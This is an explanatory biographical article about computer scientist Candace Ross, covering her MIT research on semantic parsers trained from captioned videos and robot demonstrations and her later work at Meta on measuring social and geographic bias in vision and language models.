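# Candace Ross: from grounded language research at MIT to fairness and evaluation research at Meta

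## Who is Candace Ross, and what did she study at MIT?

Candace Ross is a computer scientist who works on systems that combine language with images or video. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), she built programs that learn the meaning of sentences from videos and robot movements, without hand-labeled answers. She then joined FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research group (formerly Facebook AI Research), where she has studied how AI systems treat different groups of people and whether common tests of AI models measure what they are meant to.

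### Career

Ross spent two years at the United States Naval Academy before transferring to Howard University, where she earned a bachelor's degree in computer engineering in 2015. According to her student CV, she started at MIT the same year and held graduate fellowships from the National Science Foundation and the Ford Foundation from 2017. She spent the summer of 2018 at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, working on joint representations of images and text. At MIT, she worked in the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). Boris Katz, who heads CSAIL's InfoLab group, supervised her master's thesis, *Grounded semantic parsing using captioned videos* (2018), and her doctoral thesis, *Learning Language with Multimodal Models* (May 2022).

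The available sources don't confirm when Ross joined Meta or what her job title is. Her student CV stops in October 2018. Her papers with Adina Williams, a FAIR researcher, begin in 2022, which suggests that she moved around the time she finished her doctorate. Meta's page for FACET, a 2023 fairness benchmark by Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, lists her as an author but gives no job title. Her latest confirmed affiliation is "FAIR at Meta," on a paper from November 2025.

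Her closest collaborator at MIT was Andrei Barbu, a CSAIL researcher who had helped develop the vision software her first parser used. Yevgeni Berzak, a postdoc in computational psycholinguistics, and Battushig Myanganbayar, a CSAIL graduate student, also worked on the parser. Christopher Wang was first author on the robot study that followed, and Yen-Ling Kuo had led the work on its planner. At Meta, Williams has often co-authored her papers on fairness and evaluation.

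Ross seems to have said little in public about AI in general. Her April 2019 talk listed by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences was about the video parser, and so were her remarks in MIT News' *Machines that learn language more like kids do*. No known talk, interview or post sets out her views on AI ethics, safety or risk, though one may exist.

### Grounding and semantic parsing

A language model trained only on text learns how words go with other words. A child also learns what words refer to, for example by hearing "apple" while looking at an apple. Researchers call this grounding, which means connecting words to what they refer to in images, video or a physical setting.

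Ross's first project combined grounding with semantic parsing. A semantic parser is a program that turns a sentence into a logical expression of its meaning. "The woman is picking up an apple," for example, becomes:

λxy. woman x, pick_up x y, apple y

The λ introduces two variables, x and y. The rest lists conditions on them: x is a woman, y is an apple, and x picks up y. A computer can check conditions like these against a database or a video, which it cannot easily do with the raw sentence.

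Traditionally, people train a semantic parser by writing out the correct logical form for every training sentence. This takes time and expertise, and annotators don't always agree. The alternative is weak supervision, which means training on indirect evidence. Earlier researchers had used the answers to database queries, for instance, since a logical form that retrieves the right answer is probably correct. Video is much messier evidence, because captions leave out most of the objects and events in a clip and computer vision makes mistakes.

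### The 2018 video parser

Ross, Barbu and colleagues trained a parser on short video clips with one-sentence captions (*Grounding language acquisition by training semantic parsers using captioned videos*, 2018). Ross told MIT News that it was the first semantic parser trained on video.

Training starts with a clip and its caption. The parser looks up each word in a lexicon, which pairs words with a grammatical type and a fragment of meaning, and then combines neighboring fragments until a single expression, called a logical form, covers the sentence. In "the cup," the noun "cup" contributes the condition cup x. The word "the" takes a noun on its right, returns a noun phrase and adds nothing to the meaning. At first the parser has only 98 generic templates for how words can behave, so it also has to try new pairings of words and meanings, which produces many candidate logical forms for a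 single caption.

Each candidate goes to a vision system called the Sentence Tracker. Off-the-shelf detectors first mark possible people and objects in every frame. Ross and her co-authors set the detectors' confidence threshold low, because the system can discard a false detection later but can hardly recover an object the detectors missed. For each variable in the logical form, the Sentence Tracker links detections into a path through the video. For each condition, it runs a small statistical model of how that condition unfolds over time. It then searches for the paths that best fit the detections and conditions together, and outputs a likelihood that the logical form is true of the clip.

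That likelihood replaces the human-written answer. The parser scores a parse p of a sentence s as θ · φ(s, p), where φ is a list of the parse's features and θ is a list of weights. Training updates the weights as follows:

θ ← θ + (mean of φ over E⁺) − (mean of φ over E⁻)

Here E⁺ contains the parses compatible with the video, and E⁻ contains the incompatible ones. Both sets include only cases where the current weights don't yet rank the compatible parses clearly higher. After training, the parser no longer uses the vision system and needs only a sentence as input.

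Early in training, the parser might propose λxy. woman x, put_down x y, apple y for the sentence "The woman is picking up an apple." The Sentence Tracker finds a woman and an apple, but the apple moves the wrong way for put_down. The likelihood is therefore low, and the weights shift away from the link between "picking up" and put_down. The correct form scores well, but so do λx. woman x and λx. object x, since both are true of the clip. A shorter form never scores lower than a longer form that contains it, because the clip must satisfy every added condition. Without a correction, the parser would drift toward logical forms that mean almost nothing.

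Ross and her co-authors added two features to prevent this. One counts the words that a parse leaves without meaning, on the assumption that speakers rarely use meaningless words. The other counts new meanings for words that already have one, which discourages the parser from inventing a separate sense of "apple" for every video. Repetition also helps, because "apple" can appear in other captions with different people and actions, and few meanings fit all of those clips. For this sentence, the trained parser produced exactly the right form.

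The dataset consisted of 401 videos and 1,200 captions. The videos showed people performing 15 actions, such as picking things up and putting them down, with 20 kinds of objects. The researchers filmed in several locations and took care that neither the background nor the actor revealed the action. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk wrote the captions and could describe anything they liked, though the researchers later removed sentences that the vision system could not check, such as remarks that someone was lazy. They used 720 captions for training, 120 for tuning and 360 for testing. Trained annotators wrote correct logical forms for all the captions, but the researchers did not use these to train the parser that learned from videos.

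The table shows the main results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. An exact match requires the whole logical form to be correct, while a near miss may differ in one predicate, such as "woman" or "pick_up."

| Training signal | Exact match | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct logical forms | 0.846 | 0.939 |
| Correct forms, with 60% of judgments random | 0.217 | 0.390 |
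| Videos, full vision system | 0.201 | 0.591 |
| Correct forms, shuffled among sentences | 0.136 | 0.349 |
| Videos, object detection only | 0.046 | 0.367 |
| Videos, shuffled among sentences | 0.000 | 0.104 |

The video-trained parser gets the complete logical form right about one time in five (0.201), so MIT News was generous in writing that it could "accurately predict a sentence's meaning." That score is also not far above the score of a parser that learned from shuffled labels. The near-miss score of 0.591 is more impressive. It is well above that of the parser with 60% random judgments, although the two are about level on exact matches. The video-trained parser's errors tend to be close to the right answer. It was also doing more than matching nouns to the things in view, since exact matches nearly vanished without information about actions and relations.

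Ross and colleagues traced the remaining errors to several causes. The scoring counted a logical form as wrong if it differed from the annotators' version, even when the two meant the same thing. Object detectors often failed on small items in people's hands. Some conditions were also true nearly all the time, since every "pick up" involves a "touch" and almost every interaction involves a "hold." Shirts caused particular trouble because the vision system had difficulty distinguishing carrying a shirt from wearing one, and everyone in the videos was wearing one.

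### The 2020 robot parser

The video parser learned by observation alone. "Children interact with the environment as they're learning," Ross told MIT News in 2018, and she said the group wanted to model that next. *Learning a natural-language to LTL executable semantic parser for grounded robotics* (Wang, Ross and colleagues, 2020) was a partial step toward that goal. Its parser learned from commands paired with the movements of a simulated robot, and the parser's output could control the robot.

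The commands involved time, as in "Always take the pear and go to the tree and stay there." The researchers represented them in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "always," "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The robot operated in a small, Minecraft-like grid world with fruit to pick up and landmarks to visit.

The parser is a neural network that receives each word as an embedding, a list of numbers representing a word, sentence or image, with similar numbers for items that have similar uses. From these embeddings it produces a candidate LTL formula. Each training command comes with three demonstrations in different random environments, and if the formula forbids any of them, the reward is zero. Otherwise, a planner that can already carry out LTL formulas but has not been trained on English estimates how probable the robot's actions would be if the formula were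 its goal. The reward is the average of those probabilities.

This handles vagueness more neatly than the 2018 features did. If the robot fetched a pear, carried it to a tree and stayed there, the formula "eventually reach the tree" permits that behavior but makes the detour for the pear unlikely, so the formula scores lower. A second network is also trained to reconstruct the original command from the parser's internal representation, which helps keep the command's content in that representation.

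The researchers tested the parser on 1,000 machine-generated commands with a vocabulary of 44 words, and on 1,000 sentences from six paid annotators who described what they saw the robots do. The annotators used 266 different words and never saw the formulas. In the best-scoring setup, the predicted formula permitted all the demonstrations for 85.3% of the machine sentences and 83.3% of the human ones. Random formulas did so for 16.3% of the human sentences. The small drop between the two datasets is the paper's strongest result, since no one had written logical forms for the human sentences.

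The paper summarizes this as executing around 80% of commands successfully, but permitting a behavior is easier than producing it, and Wang and colleagues call the measure an overestimate. When the planner acted on the predicted formulas, it succeeded in at most 43.3% of environments with human sentences. The planner was responsible for some of that shortfall, since it reached only 36.7% on the machine-generated set even with formulas from a fully supervised parser. The weakly supervised parser also rarely recovered the exact formula, doing so at most 8.7% of the time, compared with 91.3% with full supervision. A typical mistake was to write "or" where the command had "and," as in "visit the flag or hold the orange, repeatedly." A few demonstrations often fit both versions. In one test, increasing the number of demonstrations per command from three to seven raised exact matches from 2% to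 14%.

### The doctoral thesis

Ross's doctoral thesis asked whether facts about child language acquisition could improve multimodal models, which take in more than one kind of input. She asked this because children learn language from a fairly modest amount of speech and from interacting with people and things, while neural language models need far more data, struggle in unfamiliar domains and learn mostly from text. The two parsers made up the half of the thesis on learning from less data and weaker supervision.

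In both parser studies, the test sentences resembled the training sentences. The other half of the thesis examined what happens when they don't. In one study, a model followed commands in a grid world, where the test commands differed systematically from the training commands. The last study tested how well vision-language models, which take in both images and text, cope when the people in an image or sentence do not fit the social biases the model has learned. By then, researchers commonly built such models by pretraining a large neural network on pictures and captions, without explicit logical forms. Ross had already studied bias in grounded embeddings with Katz and Barbu in 2021, and the subject linked her MIT research to her work at Meta.

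### Learning from child-sized data since then

Ross later returned to some of her earlier question by helping organize the 2024 and 2025 editions of BabyLM, a yearly challenge to train language models on roughly the amount of language a child encounters, up to 100 million words. The 2024 edition included a multimodal track for models that learn from images as well as text, which is close to the premise of her thesis. The challenge drew 31 submissions across all tracks that year, but none in the multimodal track beat the organizers' baseline models.

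The organizers have since folded the track into the main tracks, citing too few submissions and the failure to beat the baselines (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). Teams may still train on images, but the main tracks test models only on language tasks, so images now help only if they improve performance on those tasks. With so few entries, the result is weak evidence that vision cannot help a small language model, but it does show that no team has yet found an easy way to make it help.

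In the 2026 version of BabyLM's image-and-text dataset, half of the 100 million words are image captions, which people write to match a picture and which don't resemble how parents talk. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference matters in *EgoBabyVLM*. They compared 863 hours of video from cameras worn by young children with adult first-person video, instructional videos and captioned images. Most of the team works at Meta, but Ross is not an author.

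They first checked how closely the words in each dataset matched the pictures by comparing real pairings with shuffled ones. A score of 0 means an utterance fits its own video frame no better than a random frame, and 1 means real and shuffled pairs separate completely. Captioned images scored 0.916, instructional videos 0.193, and the children's video 0.012.

The team then trained two common types of vision-language model on each dataset, at roughly equal sizes, and tested them on matching words and sentences to pictures. The test drew its vocabulary from each model's training data, so unfamiliar words could not explain a failure. Both types approached the performance of CLIP, a widely used model trained on web-scale data, when trained on captioned images, but performed near chance when trained on first-person video. Lin and colleagues conclude that current methods depend on text that closely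 matches the images, and they have set up a public challenge to find methods that don't.

Ross's 2018 captions are at the tightly matched end of that range, since Mechanical Turk workers wrote each one to be true of its clip. She and her co-authors knew this was a simplification. They wrote that much of what people talk about is not in front of them, and they hoped to build a parser that could learn which sentences to check against the video.

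## How did she measure social bias in models that combine images and text?

Models trained on pictures and captions can pick up social stereotypes along with the meanings of words. In *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings*, Ross, Katz and Barbu (2021) adapted a standard bias test for word embeddings to models that read each word together with an image. They found biases in every model they tested. They also concluded that showing a model a picture that contradicts a stereotype does little to reduce its bias, though their results on this point are more mixed than the conclusion suggests.

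### The association test for words

Aylin Caliskan and colleagues introduced the original test, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), in 2017. They modeled it on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which infers people's associations from how quickly they sort words into categories. WEAT replaces reaction time with cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two embeddings point in nearly the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

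The test needs two groups of target words, X and Y, such as words for men and words for women. It also needs two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as words for lawyers and words for teachers. Each target word w gets a score:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

A positive score means that w is closer to the lawyer words. The difference between the two groups is:

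s(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

To compare results across tests, researchers convert this into an effect size:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Target word | Mean similarity to lawyer words | Mean similarity to teacher words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
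| he | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| woman | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| she | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

The men's scores add up to 0.20 and the women's to 0, so the group difference is 0.20. The men's average is 0.10 and the women's is 0. Dividing the difference between these averages by the standard deviation of all four scores, about 0.0935, gives an effect size of about 1.07.

If the groups are the same size, d lies between −2 and 2. It measures the gap between the groups relative to the spread of the scores, so a tiny but very consistent gap can produce a value near 2. Researchers usually add a permutation test, which repeatedly reshuffles the target words between the groups to see how often chance produces a difference that large.

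Later researchers extended WEAT to whole sentences and to single words within a sentence. Ross and her co-authors measured all three kinds of embedding because it was unclear which best reveals the biases that matter in a finished system.

### Adding images

A text-only test on "man," "woman," "lawyer" and "teacher" uses four embeddings, one for each word. In a vision-language model, a word's embedding also depends on the picture paired with it. "Man" and "woman" can each appear with a picture of a man or a woman, which makes four combinations. "Lawyer" and "teacher" can each appear with a picture of a male lawyer, a male teacher, a female lawyer or a female teacher, which makes eight more.

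These 12 embeddings allow many comparisons, and Ross and colleagues chose three that had an intuitive meaning. In their notation, Aₓ contains the embeddings of "lawyer" with pictures of male lawyers, and Aᵧ contains those with pictures of female lawyers. Bₓ and Bᵧ contain the corresponding embeddings for "teacher."

To find out whether joint embeddings are biased at all, they pooled the pictures of both groups:

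Σ s(x, Aₓ ∪ Aᵧ, Bₓ ∪ Bᵧ) − Σ s(y, Aₓ ∪ Aᵧ, Bₓ ∪ Bᵧ)

To find out whether pictures can counter a stereotype, they compared each group only with pictures of its own members:

Σ s(x, Aₓ, Bₓ) − Σ s(y, Aᵧ, Bᵧ)

Here the model receives pictures of men doing both jobs when the target is "man," and of women doing both jobs when the target is "woman." If it fully used this evidence, the result should be close to zero. But only half of the pictures go against the stereotype, since a male lawyer and a female teacher both fit it.

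To find out how much vision contributes, they kept the target word fixed and switched the pictures:

½ ( |Σ s(x, Aₓ, Bₓ) − Σ s(x, Aᵧ, Bᵧ)| + |Σ s(y, Aᵧ, Bᵧ) − Σ s(y, Aₓ, Bₓ)| )

This would be zero if the pictures made no difference. The absolute values keep shifts in opposite directions from canceling out. The published paper adds another way to study the same question, by hiding either the relevant words or the people in the images and seeing how much bias remains.

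The tests require equal numbers of images for every pairing of a group and an attribute. The researchers first searched the captions of COCO and Conceptual Captions, two collections of captioned images that had been used to train the models. The collections had so little gender and racial diversity that they could supply images for only two of the 13 tests, both on gender. COCO supplied 254 images for the test on careers and family and 229 for the test on occupations. Conceptual Captions supplied 203 and 171, respectively.

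The team therefore collected top results from Google Images for all 13 tests, bringing the dataset to 10,228 images. As a result, the gender and race labels did not come from the people in the pictures, and Ross and her co-authors expected preconceptions about identity to affect the labels' accuracy.

### What the tests found

The study's 2020 preprint tested VisualBERT and ViLBERT, and the published version added LXMERT and VL-BERT. All four models came out in 2019 and use the same basic architecture as BERT, a widely used text model.

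In one of the clearest results, European American names were more closely associated with competence than African American names in every model and for every kind of embedding, with effect sizes from 0.75 to 1.54. Other tests were less consistent, and some effects ran in opposite directions in different models.

The table shows the results for gender and occupation on the Google images. The first number in each cell is calculated from the pooled pictures, and the second only from pictures of the target's own group. Positive values mean a bias in the stereotypical direction.

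| Model | Word | Sentence | Word in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | 0.02 → −0.77 | 0.77 → 0.33 | 0.98 → 0.90 |
| ViLBERT | 0.86 → 0.05 | 0.95 → 0.22 | 1.53 → 1.46 |
| LXMERT | 1.56 → 1.33 | 1.32 → 0.58 | 0.52 → 0.34 |
| VL-BERT | 1.00 → −1.74 | 0.00 → −0.20 | 0.11 → 0.16 |

For sentences, the effect fell by more than half in the three models that initially had one, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that direct visual evidence "helps little." For words in context, however, the two largest effects barely changed. In VL-BERT's word embeddings, the effect reversed direction and became larger.

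The race tests fit the paper's conclusion better. The effect for names and competence stayed about the same, between 1.06 and 1.57. The association between European American names and pleasantness grew in some cases, such as from 0.31 to 1.54 for VisualBERT's sentence embeddings. This may be because the two groups now appear in different sets of photographs, so any other difference between those sets, such as the setting, can affect the score.

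Across all models and kinds of embedding, the number of statistically significant results went from 32 to 30 out of 72 for gender and from 51 to 54 out of 84 for race. Pictures clearly changed the embeddings but did not reliably remove the bias.

Srinivasan and Bisk (2021), in *Worst of Both Worlds*, reached a similar conclusion about VL-BERT by studying the words it predicted, which often reflected a gender stereotype rather than faithfully describing the scene.

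### Does the bias come from language or vision?

The preprint concluded that language dominates. The published version changed this to "a mixture of language and vision," except in VL-BERT, where language seems to dominate.

The masking results support the revised conclusion. On gender and occupation, ViLBERT's effect size was 1.08 with the words hidden and 0.91 with the people hidden, so neither the words nor the people were necessary for the bias. LXMERT showed the same pattern, with effect sizes of 0.92 and 1.32.

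In VL-BERT, by contrast, the association between race and pleasantness disappeared when the words were hidden (−0.01) but remained when the people were hidden (0.95). The tables label two columns "ViLBERT," but one is evidently VL-BERT. VisualBERT was not trained on masked images, so the researchers could not run the full comparison on it.

One passage in the published paper keeps part of the old conclusion, that language contributes more than vision. It cites effect sizes of 0.42 for ViLBERT and 0.467 for VisualBERT when the pictures are switched, but only 12% of those tests were statistically significant. Masking the people is also imperfect evidence about language, because the rest of the scene, such as a courtroom or classroom, stays visible and could still influence the embedding.

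A later study of a different model found a larger role for images. In *Images Speak Louder than Words*, Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024) examined GLIP, which detects objects named in a text prompt. They measured bias as the difference between how often it wrongly reported certain objects in pictures of men and in pictures of women. On the COCO dataset, hiding the people reduced this bias by about 33%, while replacing gendered words in the prompt with "person" reduced it by about 15%. However, the prompts were lists of object names, which gave language less opportunity to contribute. The balance between language and vision probably depends on the model and the task.

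### Does bias in embeddings predict bias in applications?

An association test measures distances between lists of numbers. Those distances may not correlate with how a system's use of the numbers affects people.

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether WEAT predicts harm, using English and Spanish word embeddings. They made the embeddings more or less biased, measured each version with WEAT, and then trained systems on them to work out whom a pronoun refers to or to detect hate speech. If WEAT predicts harm, embeddings with higher scores should produce systems with larger performance gaps between groups.

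The researchers found no reliable relationship across hundreds of trained models. The correlation was moderately positive for pronouns with one type of embedding, but elsewhere it was mostly absent or negative. They advised others to test applications directly.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two measurements often concerned different biases. For example, one WEAT test compared math with the arts, while the pronoun test used occupations such as doctor and secretary. When they repeated the analysis with matching words, they found moderate to high correlations in some settings but little or none in others. The mismatch therefore explains only part of the negative result.

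The same problem appears in vision-language models. Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues studied three families of these models in *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models* (2023). They found that gender bias amplification during pretraining was independent of bias amplification after fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task.

The best evidence on the other side comes from models used without fine-tuning. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) studied two versions of CLIP and BLIP-2. In one experiment, they took 1,000 face images for each of six groups defined by race and gender, and scored each image by how much closer it was to 25 very positive words than to 25 very negative ones. They then had the model retrieve the 500 best-matching texts for each image from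 about 20,000, and checked whether images with more negative scores also retrieved more negative words. Across 114 analyses of this general kind, the average correlation was 0.83.

Part of that correlation comes from the method, because the bias test and the retrieval task both use similarities in the same embedding space. Ghate and colleagues anticipated this objection.

They pointed out that the correlation varies between groups, which a purely automatic link would not explain. In one experiment with BLIP-2, the correlation was 0.86 for white women but 0.51 for Asian men. They acknowledged that their design does not fully establish causation.

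Together, these studies suggest that embedding tests are informative when an application uses the embeddings directly, as image search does, and much less informative after fine-tuning. The 2021 results are therefore limited evidence about deployed systems, because Ross and her co-authors tested only pretrained models. They called the effect of fine-tuning an open question.

### How researchers measure this bias now

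Researchers still use association tests on models whose embeddings they can access. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 tests on 131 CLIP models, using the same effect-size formula as WEAT. About 79% of the 3,406 results matched the direction of human associations, though some tests concerned harmless pairs such as flowers and insects. The choice of training data predicted bias better than architecture or size did. The results also depended heavily on whether a test used text, images or both.

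Many newer models produce text, so researchers can test their answers instead. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt-based version of the association test. The model receives a shuffled list of career and family words and must assign each one to a name such as "Ben" or "Julia." The score is the share of career words given the stereotypical name, plus the same share for family words, minus 1. If a model gave 80% of the career words to Ben and 70% of the family words to Julia, it would score 0.5. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that prompt-based tests predict a model's behavior on tasks better than embedding tests do.

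Researchers can also change the image they give a model and compare its responses. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) changes only the face in a real photograph. This avoids a weakness of the Google Images dataset, where pictures of different groups could also differ in their backgrounds.

No one seems to have directly repeated the three 2021 experiments on current models. The large CLIP study supports the finding that joint embeddings contain social biases, but it did not test whether a picture that contradicts a stereotype reduces them.

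## What has her fairness research at Meta found?

At Meta, Ross moved from measuring bias in models' embeddings to measuring it in their behavior. In her first large fairness study there, a language model was trained on text edited to change people's gender, race or age. It did better on most bias tests and lost almost no accuracy. Later studies found that vision models recognize some groups of people less reliably than others, and that image generators produced less realistic and less varied pictures when a prompt named Africa or West Asia than when it named Europe. Newer models have replaced most of those she tested, but work from 2025 and 2026 has found related problems in later image generators.

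### Rewriting text to reduce bias

A model may learn a stereotype if "women like shopping" appears often in its training text and "men like shopping" rarely does. In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022), Rebecca Qian, Ross and colleagues tried to weaken such associations by rewriting the training text. Ross was the second of six authors, and Adina Williams was the last.

Earlier programs swapped words from a list, which often caused errors. "Her" can become "him" or "his," and "black" may describe a chess piece rather than a person. The team therefore paid 524 crowdworkers to produce examples over five months. One worker marked the words in a passage that revealed gender, race or age, and a second labeled the group each word referred to. A third rewrote the passage so that one person belonged to a different group, changing every reference to that person and as little else as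 possible. This produced 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten passages. About 70% of the rewrites changed gender, and roughly 15% each changed race and age.

The researchers then trained an existing language model, BART, to do the same job. It receives a passage, a word to change and a target group. The trained model changed "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek before sliding in next to her" to "He bent over to kiss his friends cheek before sliding in next to her." It correctly changed the first "her" to "his" and left the last one alone, presumably because it refers to the friend. AugLy, a rule-based program, replaced every "her" with "him," which produced the ungrammatical "him friends cheek."

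To test whether such rewriting helps, the team ran the training text of RoBERTa, a widely used language model, through the rewriter. In each passage, the rewriter changed one randomly chosen person's demographic group to a randomly chosen one. The team then trained FairBERTa, a model with the same design as RoBERTa, on the rewritten text. They did this with 16 GB of text and again with 160 GB, each time using the same amount for FairBERTa as for RoBERTa.

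| Test | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association tests showing significant bias (%) | 53.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 36.7 |
| HolisticBias, gender (%) | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| HolisticBias, age (%) | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender (ideal: 50) | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race (ideal: 50) | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |
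| CrowS-Pairs, age (ideal: 50) | 50.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 63.2 |
| Average score on six language tasks | 83.26 | 83.32 | 84.29 | 84.65 |

Lower scores are better in the first three rows. HolisticBias measures how often a model gives significantly different probabilities to sentences that differ only in how they describe a person. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model gives a higher probability to the more stereotypical of two sentences.

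Most of the bias scores improved and task performance held steady, but the tests sometimes gave conflicting results. Among the larger models, RoBERTa scored better on race in CrowS-Pairs, while FairBERTa scored better on the association tests and HolisticBias. Qian and colleagues wrote that the best way to measure fairness was far from settled. They also warned against "fairwashing," which here would mean treating a good score, or the name FairBERTa, as proof that a model is fair.

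The team also rewrote the data used to fine-tune models, then measured how often a model's answer changed when the rewriter altered the people in a test question. For the 160 GB RoBERTa, the average rate fell from 4.66% to 3.23%, while its average task score fell from 84.29 to 83.91. The same rewriter produced both the new training data and the altered test questions, so the improvement is less impressive because the model had been trained on the kind of edit used in the test.

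Counting every changed answer as unfair also doesn't suit every task. Under some definitions, whether a comment is hate speech depends on which group it targets, so a changed answer can be correct. The racial categories are limited because the team took them from the US Census, which classifies people of Arab descent as white. The team also changed only one characteristic at a time. The rewriter weakens all associations, including factual ones, and in one passage it turned Queen Victoria into King Victor.

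### Vision models and groups of people

*FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland et al., 2023) introduced a set of 32,000 photographs showing 50,000 people for testing vision models. Ross was the last of its eight authors. Trained annotators drew a box around each person, chose from 52 labels such as "nurse" or "guitarist," and recorded 13 attributes, including apparent age, skin tone and hair type. A standard person detector found 98.4% of people with the lightest skin tone and 96.5% of those with the darkest. When its box had to match the annotators' box closely, the figures were 85.0% and 80.4%, so most of the gap was in locating people precisely. CLIP, the vision-language model from the previous section, recognized dancers 21.7 percentage points more often when annotators perceived them as women, and gardeners 16.4 points more often when they perceived them as men. These labels record appearance and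 can misgender people. Lighting also affects apparent skin tone, so three annotators judged each person, but 37% of people still have their skin tone labeled "unknown." Perceived labels are reasonable for testing whether a model responds to appearance, its only information about a person, but they don't show how well it works for people of a given gender identity or ethnicity. Only 95 people have a label outside the gender binary, which is too few for firm conclusions.

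In the same year, *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities* (Hall, Gustafson and colleagues, 2023) examined whether models recognize objects equally well beside men and women. Ross was the last of its five authors. "Zero-shot" means the model works from an object's name without training on labeled examples of it. The team tested CLIP and two models that build on it, using 25,215 images and 408 concepts. All three did better on many concepts when the person was of a particular gender, such as neckties in pictures of men. Averaging over all concepts hid most of these gaps. To check that the gaps did not come from one dataset, the researchers repeated the test on COCO. For 20 objects, CLIP did better with the same gender by more than five points in both datasets. The gaps also tended to match gender associations in an older set of word embeddings. This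 suggests that language contributes to the gaps but doesn't prove it, since the objects themselves can differ, as when annotators apply "necktie" to different things on men and women. The gender labels came from annotators' words, such as "wife" or "groom," and covered only men and women.

### Geographic gaps in generated images

Text-to-image models raise a different problem, because no single picture of "a car in Africa" is correct. Hall, Ross and colleagues proposed three indicators for such pictures in *DIG In* (2023). Melissa Hall led the study, and Ross was the second of six authors.

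The first two indicators compare generated images with real photographs. A vision model turns every image into an embedding. The researchers then draw a sphere around each real photograph, reaching as far as one of its nearest real neighbors, and calculate:

precision = generated images inside at least one sphere / all generated images

coverage = real photographs whose sphere contains a generated image / all real photographs

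Precision measures realism and coverage measures diversity. If a model generates 100 nearly identical sedans that all fall inside the spheres of the same five photographs out of 100, its precision is 100% but its coverage is 5%.

The third indicator measures how well an image matches its prompt, using CLIPScore, the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of a text and an image. The researchers compared each image only with the name of the object, so an image for "car in Africa" was compared with "car". For each object they took the 10th percentile, the score that the worst tenth of images fall below, because failures are concentrated among the low scores.

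The real photographs came from two collections, GeoDE and DollarStreet. GeoDE contains photographs of everyday objects taken by residents of six world regions, and the study used 27 objects with 180 photographs per object and region. DollarStreet contains photographs from four regions, with a focus on poor and remote places, and the study used 95 objects from it. The team tested five image generators in May and June 2023. Each prompt named an object, either alone or "in" a region or country.

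Realism and diversity were similar across regions when the prompt named no place. When it named a region, both were generally lower for Africa, West Asia and East Asia than for Europe and the Americas, measured against the real photographs in GeoDE. The cars generated for Africa were almost all boxy SUVs in rural or desert-like settings, which are rare in the real photographs. Stoves showed some of the largest differences, with precision differing by up to 70% between regions within a single model.

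Naming a region also made the images worse for most places. Realism and diversity fell in four of the five generators, and agreement with the prompt fell in all five. Some pictures showed a landscape without the object. Hall and colleagues suggested that people mention a location in a caption mainly when it is noteworthy, so a model may have learned what "Africa" looks like from travel websites and stock photographs.

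Naming a country instead of a region made the pictures more varied in most cases, so part of the problem seems to be using prompts as broad as "Africa" and "West Asia". But naming countries also introduced new clichés, such as national flags on some of the bags.

The choice of reference photographs affects the scores even more. Adding "in Africa" to a prompt generally worsened the scores measured against GeoDE but improved those measured against DollarStreet, probably because stereotyped pictures of poverty look more like the photographs in DollarStreet, which deliberately includes poor homes. A high precision score therefore means that an image resembles a particular collection, which may not represent the region. The model that produced the embeddings could also add bias, since it was trained on ImageNet, which has few images from outside the West.

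The study also compared two versions of a latent diffusion model, the kind behind Stable Diffusion, and the newer one scored lower on all three indicators. The researchers suspected the cause was its extra training on attractive images, which may have made its output less like ordinary photographs.

### Who decides what a region looks like?

Automatic scores depend on some standard of what a good picture is. For *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) asked people in three regions to judge pictures by their own standards. Ross was third of the six authors.

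After quality checks, the study had 20 annotators in Africa (Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa), 17 in Europe (Great Britain, Italy, Romania and Spain) and 23 in Southeast Asia (Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand). They made more than 65,000 annotations of GeoDE photographs and of images from two generators. The images showed bags, cars, cooking pots, dogs, plates of food and storefronts. In one task, annotators chose which of two images was more similar to a third and which was more appealing. In the other, they said which regions an object and its background could come from.

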